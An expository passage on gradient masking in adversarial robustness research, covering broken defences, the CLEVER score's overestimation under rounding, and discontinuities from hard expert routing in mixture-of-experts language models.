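A network shows gradient masking if adversarial perturbations exist but its gradients are useless for finding them. The unit with rounding is an extreme case. A gradient search that starts at 0.34 never moves, so it misses an attack about 0.01 away. A failed search therefore does not prove that a network is robust.

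Masking can occur without jumps. Qin and colleagues found it in networks whose loss curved too sharply for weak attacks to succeed. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) therefore treats masking as a matter of degree.

Masking misled many researchers who proposed defences. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference. The proposers of all nine claimed, without formal proof, that their defences resisted attackers with full access to the network. Seven relied on masked gradients, and Athalye and colleagues defeated six of these completely and one partially. The causes of masking included non-differentiable operations, numerical instability, randomness, and long computations in which gradients vanish or explode.

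One of the seven defences converted pixel values into a discrete code. Combined with adversarial training, it reportedly had 80 percent accuracy under attack, but Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30 percent. Adversarial training alone gave about 50 percent, so adding the code made the network less robust. They explain that the attack used in training was too weak to prepare the network for a stronger one.

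In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen more defences from leading conferences, even though almost all the original papers had included attacks designed for their particular defence. Most of the defences added no robustness.

One of the thirteen defenses used a deliberately discontinuous activation, which keeps the $k$ largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. Its gradient is generally not zero, because the kept values pass through unchanged. But the gradient is accurate only very close to the input, and changing the input by less than 0.1 percent can make the loss jump. The reported accuracy under attack was 50.0 percent for an adversarially trained network, while Tramèr and colleagues found 0.16 percent.

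Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of masking, such as an attack whose success rate does not rise when it is allowed to change the image more. Other researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence did not rely on masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the list does not cover every case, as Athalye and colleagues had cautioned.

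### Masking and the CLEVER score

Masking can also distort robustness measures that do not run an attack. CLEVER uses random samples to estimate a network's largest gradient near a given input. In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) considers a vulnerable network that first rounds its input. Every sampled gradient is then zero, so CLEVER treats the network as constant and rates it as highly robust.

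CLEVER is meant only for Lipschitz functions, which excludes rounding. Goodfellow gets around this by replacing each jump with a very steep ramp, which makes the rounding function Lipschitz. If the ramps are narrow enough, CLEVER's samples will almost certainly miss them. For images the ramps have to be extremely narrow, because each sample has thousands of pixel values that could land on one. With 512,000 samples of an image with 3,072 inputs, the ramps can fill only about one part in 100 billion of each rounding step if the samples are to have a 98 percent chance of missing every ramp.

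Goodfellow also points out that computers round all numbers, so a function that is Lipschitz in theory may not be in practice. For example, a sigmoid's gradient can be so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and CLEVER gives no warning when this happens.

In their later paper on CLEVER, Weng and colleagues reply that they use the class scores before any final sigmoid or softmax, which avoids saturation at that step. They also argue that if the gradient is masked only in a small area, sampling many points is likely to find gradients outside it. Sigmoids in hidden layers can still saturate, however, and sampling doesn't help with rounding, which masks the gradient everywhere. Weng and colleagues treat rounding as a separate problem.

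### Hard routing between experts

Many large language models contain similar jumps. In a mixture-of-experts layer, a router scores a set of subnetworks, called experts, and runs only the few with the highest scores. When two experts tie for the last available place, a tiny change in the input can replace one with the other and make the output jump. Li and Wicker (2026) report in *Variational Routing* that every non-proprietary model in the top fifty of LMArena's text leaderboard used this design. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* how they ran the same model in two programs whose arithmetic differed only by rounding errors. About 10 percent of routing decisions differed, and 94 percent of tokens (words or parts of words) used a different expert in at least one layer. The KL divergence between the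 programs' predicted probabilities was 0.0015, compared with 0.0006 for a model without routing. Making the second program reuse the first one's choices of experts halved the divergence to 0.00075, so differences in routing caused much of it.

Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, prove that although ties have zero volume, a continuous random path through the input space eventually hits one with probability 1. They remove the jumps by also running experts that score just below the cutoff, with weights that fade smoothly to zero. This lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 35.5 to 34.4 on ordinary text and from 44.2 to 42.9 on adversarially altered text. The alterations raised perplexity by about a quarter with or without the smoothing, so the gain was in general accuracy more than in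 robustness. The smoothed model also ran half an extra expert on average. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2024), in *ReMoE*, use ReLU to set each expert's weight, which replaces the jumps with kinks. DenseMixer, described in *ProbMoE* (2026), uses a straight-through slope during training but leaves the routing unchanged when the model is in use, so the jumps remain.
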